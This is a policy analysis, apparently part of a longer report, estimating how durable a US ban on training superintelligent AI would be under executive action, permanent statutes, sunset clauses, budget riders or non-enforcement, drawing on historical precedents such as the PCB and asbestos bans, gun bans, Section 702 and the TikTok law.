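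A late rule therefore has roughly the same 54% chance of surviving the next election as an executive order, assuming that a hostile president brings a hostile Congress. Recent history supports that assumption. The presidency has changed parties five times since 1996, and each time the new president's party began with at least narrow control of both chambers. Every new president except Obama, in 2009, used the CRA. A single chamber that supported the ban could save it by refusing to pass the resolution.

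### Orders aimed at one company

An agency could avoid the CRA by dealing with companies one at a time. The act does not cover "rules of particular applicability," which include orders based on one company's circumstances. The letter to Anthropic is a plausible example because it named one company and two of its models. An administration could send similar orders to the few companies that can train the most advanced models, and together those orders might have much the same effect as a general ban.

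Congress would then have no rule to cancel under the traditional reading of the act. The California waivers make this less certain, because the GAO had considered them the same kind of specific decision. But a new president would hardly need Congress's help. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic with a letter, and a new commerce secretary could do the same for every company on the first day.

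## Statutes without an end date

A new administration could not lift a statutory ban on advanced AI on its own. Repeal usually takes a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president's signature. No party has had all three by itself since early 2010, so a statutory ban would be much more likely to survive each election than a ban by executive action. Opponents could still weaken it with fewer votes, or attach a repeal to a bill that Congress has to pass.

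### How often one party could repeal a ban alone

Since the Senate adopted the 60-vote threshold in 1975, only the Democrats have held the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats at the same time, and they have done so in only two periods. They had 61 senators during Jimmy Carter's first two years, from January 1977 to January 1979. Under Barack Obama they had 60, counting two independents, for about six months between July 2009 and February 2010, with a gap of a month after Senator Ted Kennedy died. Republicans have not held more than 55 Senate seats since 1975.

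Sixty Senate seats do not guarantee 60 votes. In 1978, for example, a filibuster killed a labor bill that President Carter supported. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026). The political scientist Gregory Wawro told Greene that they will not all vote the same way.

The White House has changed parties eight times since 1975, and after two of those changes the new president's party had 60 senators at some point in the next two years. Assuming, as before, that a president from the other party would want to end the ban 80% of the time, an election would have about a 12% chance of leading to a one-party repeal (0.58 × 0.25 × 0.8). The ban would therefore have an 88% chance of surviving an election, compared with 54% for an executive order.

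That estimate leaves out repeals that both parties support. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills, and paid for it partly with a surtax on better-off retirees. Those retirees protested, and in late 1989 large majorities of both parties voted to repeal most of the law. Republicans held the White House and Democrats held both chambers of Congress throughout.

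### Ways to weaken a ban with fewer votes

Congress probably couldn't use budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, to repeal an AI ban outright, but it could remove the ban's financial penalties. It did this with the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law. Republicans failed to repeal the act in the summer of 2017, but that December they used reconciliation to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, while the requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute.

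In their 2025 budget law, Republicans did the same to the fines for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards. They also tried to exempt gun silencers from a 1934 law that taxes them and requires their registration. The Senate parliamentarian let them cut the $200 tax to zero but advised that ending registration would break the reconciliation rules. By the same logic, a simple majority could abolish the fines in an AI ban and take back unspent money from the agency enforcing it, but probably couldn't abolish prison terms. The Sanders-Casar bill relies mainly on prison terms and the "corporate death penalty," so it is less vulnerable to reconciliation than a ban backed only by fines would be.

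Opponents can also attach a repeal to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as one that funds the government. The ban on exporting crude oil ended this way. After the Arab oil embargo, Congress told the president in 1975 to restrict exports, with limited exceptions. The ban lasted through five changes of party in the White House. By 2015 fracking had produced a glut of American oil, and producers wanted to sell it abroad. Obama's White House threatened in October to veto a separate bill lifting the ban. In December congressional leaders put the repeal into a huge spending bill, along with an extension of tax credits for wind and solar power, and Obama signed it.

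The oil export ban restrained a rich industry for 40 years, but for most of that time producers lost little by selling at home because the United States imported much of its oil. Congress lifted the ban within a few years after it became expensive, and an AI ban would be expensive from the start.

A third approach is to leave the ban in place but narrow what it covers. The Volstead Act of 1919, which enforced Prohibition, treated any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. In March 1933 Congress raised the limit for beer to 3.2%, and Americans in many states could buy it legally by April, eight months before the Twenty-First Amendment ended Prohibition. Congress could weaken an AI ban just as easily by raising its threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^28, or by applying it only to systems that exceed people in "all" domains instead of "most." Such an amendment would normally need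 60 votes too, but senators could defend it as a technical update, and few voters would notice it in a thousand-page defense bill.

### If the Senate abolishes the 60-vote rule

Senate Democrats are divided over whether to use their new majority to end the filibuster for legislation. On December 1, 2026, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen, who wants to abolish the rule, for the party's Senate leadership. Schumer has refused to commit either way since the midterms (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). This year Trump has also called for an end to the filibuster (Phillips 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*).

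Abolishing the filibuster now would do little for an AI ban that Trump opposes, because he could veto the bill. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) makes this point about Democratic legislation in general and suggests that even the most sweeping reform might have no effect until 2029. The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), expects the filibuster in its current form to end if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. He reasons that with 56 seats they could change the rules even if a few of their own senators voted no. This is one commentator's forecast, and Democrats could lose seats in 2028, but it is plausible enough to consider when estimating how long a ban might last.

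Without the filibuster, a Democratic president and Congress could pass a ban in 2029 with no Republican votes, and a Republican president and Congress could repeal it the same way in 2033. In seven of the eight times the presidency has changed parties since 1975, the new president's party began with control of both chambers, if only narrowly (the exception was Ronald Reagan's in 1981). If every president who opposed the ban and had such control could repeal it, its chance of surviving one election would fall from 88% to about 60%.

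Narrow majorities often fail to repeal laws, though. In July 2017 Republicans held 52 Senate seats and needed only a simple majority to repeal parts of the ACA, but their last attempt that summer failed by 49 votes to 51. If half of such attempts failed, the ban would have about an 80% chance of surviving one election. Abolishing the filibuster to pass the ban would therefore make it noticeably less likely to last, but its supporters might have no other way to pass it.

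### How long statutes have lasted

The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. In his interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik summarized their result as a 4% to 5% chance that a program would die or "mutate" in each year of its first decade. At that rate, 81% to 85% of programs would get through a four-year term intact, and 60% to 66% would get through ten years. The researchers also found that programs were at greater risk when the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted since their creation.

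These programs mostly spend money, so they have beneficiaries who will defend them. A ban has fewer natural defenders, but it doesn't need a large annual budget, and Congress often ends programs by denying them funding.

In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and reference works for major laws repealed outright between 1877 and 2012, then used survival analysis to estimate what raised the risk of repeal. Repeal became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law. The state of the party in power had the largest effects. That party was most likely to repeal laws when it was ideologically united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, the model implies that a large increase in unity (one standard deviation) roughly tripled the probability of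 repeal. For a majority that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity had no effect.

Their measure of time in the minority gives a party one point for each chamber it did not control in each of the previous five Congresses, so the maximum is 10. Republicans scored 9 in 1995. If they lost both chambers in every election from 2026 through 2030 and won both in 2032, they would score 7. A ban that Democrats passed alone in 2029 could therefore face a new Republican majority in 2033 under conditions close to those most likely to lead to repeal, especially if Republicans had spent those years campaigning against it.

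A ban passed with votes from both parties, perhaps under Trump in 2027 or 2028, may not last longer than one passed by a single party. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that later Congresses amended significant laws sooner if diverse coalitions had written them than if strong, unified ones had. In a later project, Maltzman and Shipan again found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government. One likely explanation is that a compromise contains provisions that each side wants to remove as soon as it can.

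Thrower reported the opposite for executive orders, which presidents were less likely to revoke if a predecessor had issued them under divided government. But an amendment, unlike a repeal, can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A bipartisan ban would probably have its details changed more often but face less risk of a party promising to abolish it. That trade is good for supporters only if they don't lose major details, such as the definition of superintelligence.

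All three statistical studies find that political change after a law passes affects its durability. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* better explains why some laws resist that change. It follows reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline regulation, and argues that lasting reforms destroy the old arrangement of agencies, lobbies and committees. Airline deregulation is the clearest success. After the 1978 law, Congress closed the board that had set fares and routes, airlines rebuilt their networks, and nobody could easily restore the old system. The 1986 tax reform cut rates and removed many tax breaks but left the same committees and lobbyists in place, and Congress added many new breaks over the following years.

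An AI ban that left the leading companies with their staff, chips and lobbyists would look more like the tax reform. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) concludes from Patashnik's cases that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made. The Sanders-Casar bill would at least fit that lesson by creating a new department with a stake in the ban. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older Americans would mobilize to protect Medicare, but an AI ban would have no such constituency.

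Campaigns to repeal major laws often fail, even with a party behind them. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major repeal drives in domestic policy since 1900. Democrats called for repealing all or part of the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, but never succeeded. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act. The third drive ended Prohibition after less than 14 years, even though Prohibition was in the Constitution and repeal required two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Prohibition was the only outright ban of the three. As an AI ban would, it outlawed something that many people wanted and that others could make in secret.

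Mayhew and Yan found that all three fights mostly divided rural states from urban ones. Opinion on AI has not split that way so far, which slightly improves the odds for a ban.

### PCBs and asbestos under one law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allows an unusually direct comparison between a ban written by Congress and one left to an agency. In the Act, Congress banned PCBs, oily chemicals used to insulate electrical equipment, and gave the EPA the power to write rules for other dangerous substances, including asbestos.

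The PCB ban took effect in stages, with most manufacturing illegal from 1979. The EPA could allow certain contained uses and grant exemptions, but it could not drop the ban. In 1980 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the EPA's rules for exempting too much. Congress rewrote much of the act in 2016 but kept the PCB ban, which has lasted through eight changes of party in the White House.

The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in 1991. The judges held that the agency lacked substantial evidence and had not properly considered less burdensome measures, as the Toxic Substances Control Act then required. George H. W. Bush was president at both times, so the reversal did not result from an election. The EPA did not ban asbestos again for 33 years.

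Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were still known to import. In 2025 Trump's EPA said it would reconsider the rule, and the Fifth Circuit paused the lawsuits against it for six months (National Law Review, *EPA’s 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused as Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance*, 2025). But in June 2026 the agency's lawyers defended the ban before the same court, and the judges asked only whether the challengers had the right to sue (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026).

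Companies had also begun to adapt by then. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the industry withdrew one of its arguments in May because its members were already complying with the requirement it concerned. Evidently, a rule can survive a hostile administration's first review if it stays in force long enough for companies to adjust.

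This comparison makes statutes look somewhat more durable than they are. Monsanto, the only significant American producer of PCBs, had decided to stop making them before the ban took effect, so no large company had much reason to seek repeal, whereas asbestos still had many users in 1989. But the legal difference would matter for AI regardless of how the industry responded. An agency that banned large training runs under a general safety law would have to show a court that its evidence about future systems justified the cost, and evidence about systems that nobody has built is easy to attack. If Congress wrote the ban itself, companies could challenge it only on constitutional grounds, and courts would mostly defer to Congress on whether the danger was real.

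### Could Congress forbid its successors to repeal a ban?

Under the traditional rule, a clause in the ban requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it would not bind a later Congress. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature cannot limit the powers of the next, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress remains free to repeal an earlier one's statutes. A new majority could therefore repeal the two-thirds clause and the ban in the same bill.

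The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged this rule in 2002. They argued that nothing in the Constitution's text forbids Congress to entrench a statute, and that each Congress already binds its successors in other ways. It borrows money that later taxpayers must repay, admits new states and confirms judges who serve for life. Even an ordinary statute binds later Congresses to some extent, because it stays in force until one of them has the votes to repeal it. Posner and Vermeule saw entrenchment as a tool that legislators could use well or badly, like any other, and that would let the government make promises people believed.

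John Roberts (a law professor, not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied that the Constitution gives every Congress the same legislative power, and that entrenchment would let a majority keep governing after voters had removed it. Taking on debt or admitting a new state limits what a later Congress can sensibly do, but does not take away its power to pass a law by majority vote. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position. They objected to letting a bare majority require a supermajority for repeal, but saw merit in entrenchment when the original measure must pass by the same supermajority, as a constitutional amendment does.

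The replies are more convincing on democratic grounds, and courts have shown no sign of adopting Posner and Vermeule's view. If a bare majority could entrench an AI ban, a different majority could instead entrench a guarantee that companies may build superintelligence without restrictions, and whichever party won first would settle the matter for decades. The filibuster is less objectionable by McGinnis and Rappaport's standard, because passing a ban and repealing it both take 60 votes.

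Congress can still make repeal more expensive. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. The government could promise by contract to compensate AI companies that scrapped their chips if a later Congress lifted the ban. But the companies would then have a reason to lobby for repeal, and the payments would hardly deter a government that spends trillions of dollars a year.

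### The case against a ban that is hard to repeal

Mistakes in a statute can take decades to correct. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the clause came to cover pesticide residues in processed food that posed almost no risk. The EPA tried to ignore trivial risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the statute did not allow this. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

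A fixed computing threshold could become too loose or too strict. Better training methods would let developers build dangerous systems using less computing than the threshold, while cheaper computing might lead hospitals and weather services to train harmless specialized models above it. A threshold based on human performance requires someone to decide which tests count, and companies can train a model to do badly on those tests.

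If Congress can't fix such problems, other people will try to. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, worries that people who see a text as practically unamendable will try to change it through interpretation instead. For an AI ban, this would move the real decisions to government lawyers and judges, who could narrow the definition of "superintelligence" until it covered nothing that a company wanted to build. Supporters would then need 60 senators to restore the law's original meaning, so the difficulty of amending it might lose them the ban.

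The usual remedy is to put the prohibition in the statute and let an agency adjust the numerical limits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, and lets the European Commission change that figure. In the United States, a president who opposed the ban could use this arrangement to raise the limit until the ban had no effect.

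Congress could prevent that by letting the agency tighten the limit but never loosen it. Federal law already does this for appliance efficiency standards. In its last days, the Clinton administration issued a strict standard for central air conditioners, which the George W. Bush administration replaced with a weaker one in 2002. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the law forbade the change, and the stricter standard took effect in 2006. A similar clause would protect an AI threshold through a change of party with no further vote in Congress. The drawback is that the agency could not raise the limit if it had set it too low or learned that larger models were safe. The hospital with a harmless model would then have to wait for Congress to amend the law, which would take 60 votes in the Senate.

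## Statutes with sunset clauses and bans renewed through the budget

Congress could avoid being stuck with a mistaken ban for decades by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Opponents of a permanent ban usually need a House majority, 60 senators and the president to repeal it. They could block a renewal with just a House majority (or a Speaker who never schedules a vote), 41 senators, or a president whose veto Congress can't override. Neither party is likely to hold the House, 60 Senate seats and the presidency at once, so a renewal would probably need votes from both.

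### Ending a ban by date, by law or by agency

Congress can write a ban that ends on a set date, when Congress passes another law, or when an agency takes some step. A ban with a set date lapses unless Congress extends it. A ban that lasts until Congress passes another law is nearly permanent, because it continues if Congress does nothing. A ban that an agency can end lasts about as long as the president wants it to. The current Congress has AI bills of all three types.

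Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would create a testing program in the Energy Department for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill is closer to compulsory inspection than to a ban, because developers could still train systems and use them in-house, and the department would have no express power to refuse a deployment.

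The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill sets no end date for the duty to take part or the prohibition on deployment. Once the program ended, no developer could take part in it, so the testing requirement, read literally, would unintentionally become a permanent ban on deploying advanced systems.

Courts would more likely decide that the duty had ended with the program, because they try not to read a statute as requiring the impossible. The literal reading would also outlaw all deployment during the period of up to 90 days that the bill gives the department to set up the program, which the sponsors can hardly have intended. Still, a prohibition can stay in force when the only exemption from it is no longer available in practice. Federal law bars people convicted of felonies from having guns but lets them apply to get the right back. Since 1992 Congress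 has forbidden the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to spend money on individuals' applications. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not restore the right when the bureau left an application unanswered.

Adding a sentence to S. 2938 could settle the question either way. The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to committee in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so the sponsors could add that sentence if they reintroduce the bill in January.

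Sanders's data center moratorium, S. 4214, would last until Congress passed another law ending it. As referred to committee, the bill would forbid building or upgrading AI data centers. To lift the ban, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the gains, and that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

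The conditions would have little legal force. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could lift the moratorium without meeting any of them. They might still matter politically, because they give supporters a list of demands to bargain over. The moratorium would therefore last about as long as a statute with no end date. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. That ban has no ending clause, so it would continue after the moratorium ended unless Congress repealed it too.

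### How a president could end the Sanders-Casar pause

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new federal regulator was "up and running" and had "established clear rules and model review processes," according to the summary by Sanders and Casar.

A president who opposed the pause could end it by staffing the new department quickly, publishing a few lenient rules and declaring the condition met. Delay could prolong the pause, whether because a president who supported it took years to write the rules or because Congress refused to fund the department.

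An administration can decide for itself that such a condition has been met, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with genetically engineered salmon. In December 2015, a month after the FDA approved the fish, Congress told the agency to keep it off the market until the agency published final labeling guidelines. The FDA never published them, but in March 2019 it lifted its import ban, saying that the Agriculture Department's new labeling rules met Congress's requirement. Sen. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who had championed the restriction, objected without success.

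Opponents of weak AI rules could sue, and they would have a reasonable argument. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the purpose of the rules as ensuring "safe and secure development and deployment of AI," and since 2024 courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. But a plaintiff must first show an injury. In a 2013 surveillance case, the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending," which is hard to show for a system that nobody has built. Meanwhile, a company could start training as soon as the rules took effect.

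If Congress canceled the department's first rules under the Congressional Review Act, the law would treat them as never having taken effect, so the pause would arguably resume. A Congress that wanted to get rid of strict rules might therefore hesitate to cancel them. The sponsors could protect the pause more directly by writing minimum requirements for the rules into the statute, such as which tests a model must pass, and by requiring Congress to approve the rules before the pause ends.

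### Two gun bans with end dates

Congress has put end dates on two firearm bans. One lapsed at its first deadline, and the other is still in force after almost 40 years.

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semiautomatic "assault weapons" and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. An earlier version had passed the House by only 216 votes to 214. The ban's ten-year limit had helped win over reluctant members. George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Gun-rights groups then turned against the whole bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September.

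Congress has not restored the assault weapons ban. A new ban got only 40 votes in the Senate in 2013. The House passed one in 2022, by 217 to 213, but the Senate did not. Americans have bought millions of the rifles since the old ban lapsed, so a new one would either leave them in private hands or require the government to collect them. AI models trained after a ban lapsed would present the same difficulty, and they would be harder to collect because people can copy them.

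The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988, which bans guns that can pass through a metal detector unnoticed, also began with a ten-year limit. Congress renewed it in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024, the last time until 2031. The 2013 renewal passed without a recorded vote, hours before the deadline. Some Democrats wanted to tighten the act that year because people had begun to make plastic guns with 3D printers, but Republicans would accept only an unchanged renewal.

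No sizable industry made undetectable guns, and gun owners gave up nothing they already had. The assault weapons ban outlawed popular products and divided the parties. An AI ban would be much more like the assault weapons ban, at least in its cost to the industry. Even if an AI ban were popular enough to survive, the 2013 renewal of the undetectable guns ban suggests that Congress would find it easier to extend an old limit than to update it.

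### A power near its deadline and one past it

As of early December 2026, Congress is having trouble renewing two other temporary laws, although leaders of both parties have supported them. These laws give the government powers instead of banning anything, so the president usually lobbies to renew them, but might not do so for an AI ban.

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his AI reporting requirement, is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and the second from October to November 2025. Congress has since passed three short extensions, to January 30, September 30 and December 11,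 2026. A pending bill would extend the act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

The latest extension passed easily because it was part of a stopgap law to keep the government open. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. The same law extended more than a dozen other expiring provisions, on subjects from grain inspection to cybersecurity. An AI ban could survive for years if it were extended in the same way. But each extension would last only a few months, and companies would treat every deadline as a possible end to the ban.

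Congress also used the act's first expiration dates to drop the controls that businesses disliked most. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four powers expire in 1953: requisitioning property, capping prices and wages, settling labor disputes, and controlling consumer and real estate loans. It kept the powers to give defense orders priority and to help companies expand production. The Korean War was ending, so wartime controls had lost much of their purpose, but a ban on training AI still has more in common with the powers Congress dropped.

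The surveillance power in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired at the end of June 12, 2026. It had let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Congress had renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But in June 2026 President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats opposed an extension, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports. Attempts at a temporary extension failed "in bipartisan fashion," according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

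The agencies have nevertheless kept collecting. A special court approves the scope of the surveillance each year, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law lets each approval run its full term even if the power itself has expired. The current approval lasts until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Surveillance under Section 702 can therefore continue for about nine months after the power's formal expiry.

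Some lawmakers want to revive the power through the annual defense bill before the new Democratic majority takes office. That majority would probably insist on changes, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). As of November 18, lawmakers had not settled whether the defense bill would include it. Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who wants agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

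The deadline gave Wyden leverage because the agencies need a new law. With an AI ban, that leverage would go to the companies, which could wait for supporters to seek an extension and ask for exemptions in return. The ban could also lapse because of a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over an unpopular nomination.

### Bans renewed through the budget

Congress can also impose a restriction through a rider, a condition in a spending law that forbids using federal money for some purpose. Most riders expire with the funding, usually after a year, but Congress has renewed many of them for decades.

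Since January 1996, a budget rider has barred the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. It has lasted through five changes of party in the White House. Its effect has shifted a good deal in that time, even though its wording has stayed nearly the same. The rider restricts only federal money, so the biologist James Thomson was able to use private funding to isolate human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The next year, government lawyers concluded that the rider allowed federal funding for research on cells that others had already extracted. George W. Bush limited this funding in 2001, Barack Obama expanded it in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld Obama's policy in 2012.

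A rider from December 2015 restricts private companies much more. It forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for a clinical trial that would use embryos with genetic changes that a resulting child could pass on. A separate statute makes it illegal to run such a trial without first applying to the FDA. Because the agency must treat the application as never received, nobody can lawfully start the trial, even with private money. The rider doesn't cover privately funded laboratory work that stops short of a pregnancy.

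In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the genome editing rider out of a draft spending bill, but the full committee put it back within two weeks. Riders tend to survive because lawmakers start from last year's text, so someone has to propose removing a rider and get both chambers and the president to agree. A fight over a rider also risks a government shutdown.

Stopgap laws make riders even more durable. The one that Congress passed in September 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), continues spending "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's laws. It drops only the few provisions it lists and keeps the rest automatically. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, which summarizes a Democratic draft for the previous year, describes the same approach. If funding lapses, the riders lapse too, but agencies then have little money to spend on what the riders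 prohibited.

Congress does not always renew a rider. From 2005 it barred the Agriculture Department from paying for inspections at horse slaughterhouses, which needed those inspections to legally sell meat for people to eat. Congress dropped the rider in November 2011, and companies began preparing to open plants. A lawsuit delayed them, and Congress restored the rider in January 2014 before any plant had opened. An AI company with its chips already in place could take advantage of a gap much shorter than two years.

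An administration can also get around a rider. For more than 32 years, the rider on gun rights blocked individuals' applications to have those rights restored. But it names only ATF, so in March 2025 Trump's Justice Department moved the job of restoring them from ATF to another office.

A rider could stop the government from paying for superintelligence research, but the leading AI companies don't depend on federal grants. It could stop private training only if another law already required permission to train. Under the charter system in the Sanders-Casar bill, for example, Congress could forbid the new department to process applications, and no new company could then get a charter. That ban would last as long as Congress kept copying the rider into each year's spending law. Opponents of a ban could also use a rider to forbid the department to spend money enforcing it. Since December 2014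 a rider has protected state medical marijuana programs from federal prosecution in this way, although the drug remains illegal under federal law.

### The case for a temporary ban

Gersen, the law professor who compared temporary and permanent laws, argues that Congress should lean toward temporary ones when it responds to a newly recognized risk. Lawmakers know least about a danger when they first face it, and a recent disaster may have frightened them into overreacting. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. It also makes officials who want a renewal explain how the law has worked. And it can be easier to pass, because opponents fight less hard against a law that will expire.

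All of this applies to AI, since nobody knows how dangerous the systems of 2034 will be or how well researchers will be able to control them. A ban passed after an AI disaster might easily cover too much. Sunset clauses have also led to permanent laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an end date in 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress also kept extending a temporary ban on fentanyl-like drugs until it made it permanent in 2025.

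But the two Patriot Act provisions that stayed temporary lapsed in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them. Kysar doubts that expiry dates bring better information, and argues that they encourage lobbying because interest groups must give lawmakers attention, and often money, each time a deadline approaches. AI companies could afford to do this indefinitely, while groups that support a ban would have to raise money for each renewal.

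The argument for temporary laws is weaker when one kind of mistake is much harder to correct than the other. Congress could lift a ban that it had renewed unnecessarily, but if someone built superintelligence during a lapse, Congress could not undo it. That is a good reason to make a ban hard to end, although Congress might only be able to pass a temporary one. For supporters, a seven-year ban would still be much better than a permanent ban that narrowly failed to pass.

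### A seven-year ban enacted in 2027

Suppose a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations becomes law on July 1, 2027, and expires on July 1, 2034. Two presidential elections take place in between. If the ban has the same chance of surviving each election as the 88% estimated for a permanent statute, it has a 77% chance of reaching its end date. The real figure may be slightly higher, because opponents have less reason to repeal a law that will soon expire.

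The Congress elected in November 2032 would then decide whether to renew the ban, a few months before the 2034 midterms. Suppose the House, 60 senators and the president each have an 80% chance of supporting renewal. This figure is a guess, and probably too high if either party has turned against the ban. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three support renewal is 51%. If they always decide the same way, it is 80%. Overall, the ban would have a 40% to 62% chance of still being in force on July 2, 2034, compared with 77% for the same ban without an end date.

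A company that expected the ban to lapse would start preparing before the vote. Large data centers can take two years or more to plan and build, so it would order chips and electricity by 2032. By the spring of 2034 it would have billions of dollars' worth of equipment that would be underused if the ban were renewed, which would give it a much stronger reason to lobby against renewal.

Supporters would also need to lower the limit on training compute. If the computing needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that took 10^26 operations to train in 2027 would take about 5 × 10^22 in 2034. Renewing the ban with the same limit would therefore allow many of the systems it was meant to stop, and opponents might readily agree to that. Congress might instead pass a series of short extensions, first to September 30 and then to December, after the midterms. Each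 one would give 41 senators another chance to end the ban.

Congress could make renewal more likely by including special procedures for the renewal vote in the original ban, such as a time limit on debate that prevents a filibuster. It did this in 2003 when it banned imports from Burma for a year at a time. Congress renewed that ban every year through 2012, under both Bush and Obama, and let it lapse in 2013 after Burma's military rulers began to share power. Few American companies depended on Burmese goods, so the renewals were easy. For an AI ban, if a simple-majority vote raised the chance of Senate approval from 80% to 90%, the chance of renewal would rise from 51% to 58%, again assuming independent decisions.

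The ban could also copy a feature of Section 702. Regulators could issue each large AI company a yearly order not to train above the limit, and the statute could keep every order in force for its full term even if the ban expired. Orders issued in late June 2034 would bind companies for almost another year. The Congress that convened in January 2035 would then have more than five months to restore the ban before anyone could legally start a training run above the limit.

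Alternatively, Congress could require a review in 2034 and let the ban continue unless lawmakers voted to end it. Congress could easily ignore the review, just as it has missed six-month meetings on national emergencies, so the statute could let any member force a vote on repeal that year, with a simple majority enough in each chamber. The ban would then be easier to repeal in 2034 than an ordinary statute, but opponents would still need a majority in each chamber and the president's support, and 41 senators could not end the ban by blocking a vote.

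## A statute that stays on the books but is not enforced

A president who opposes a statutory ban on advanced AI can often end its effect without a repeal. The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and handles most of the government's civil lawsuits, and a president can order it not to bring cases under a particular law. Donald Trump did this for a year with a law against the video app TikTok. The Supreme Court had unanimously upheld that law and Congress never repealed it, but it kept TikTok out of American app stores for less than four weeks.

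### How Trump suspended the TikTok law

President Biden signed the TikTok law on April 24, 2024. Congress had passed it as part of a foreign aid package, 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or spread propaganda. From January 19, 2025, the law barred app stores from offering TikTok and hosting companies from keeping it running unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Violators faced civil fines of up to $5,000 per user, the journalist Charlie Savage reported. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory reach $850 billion.

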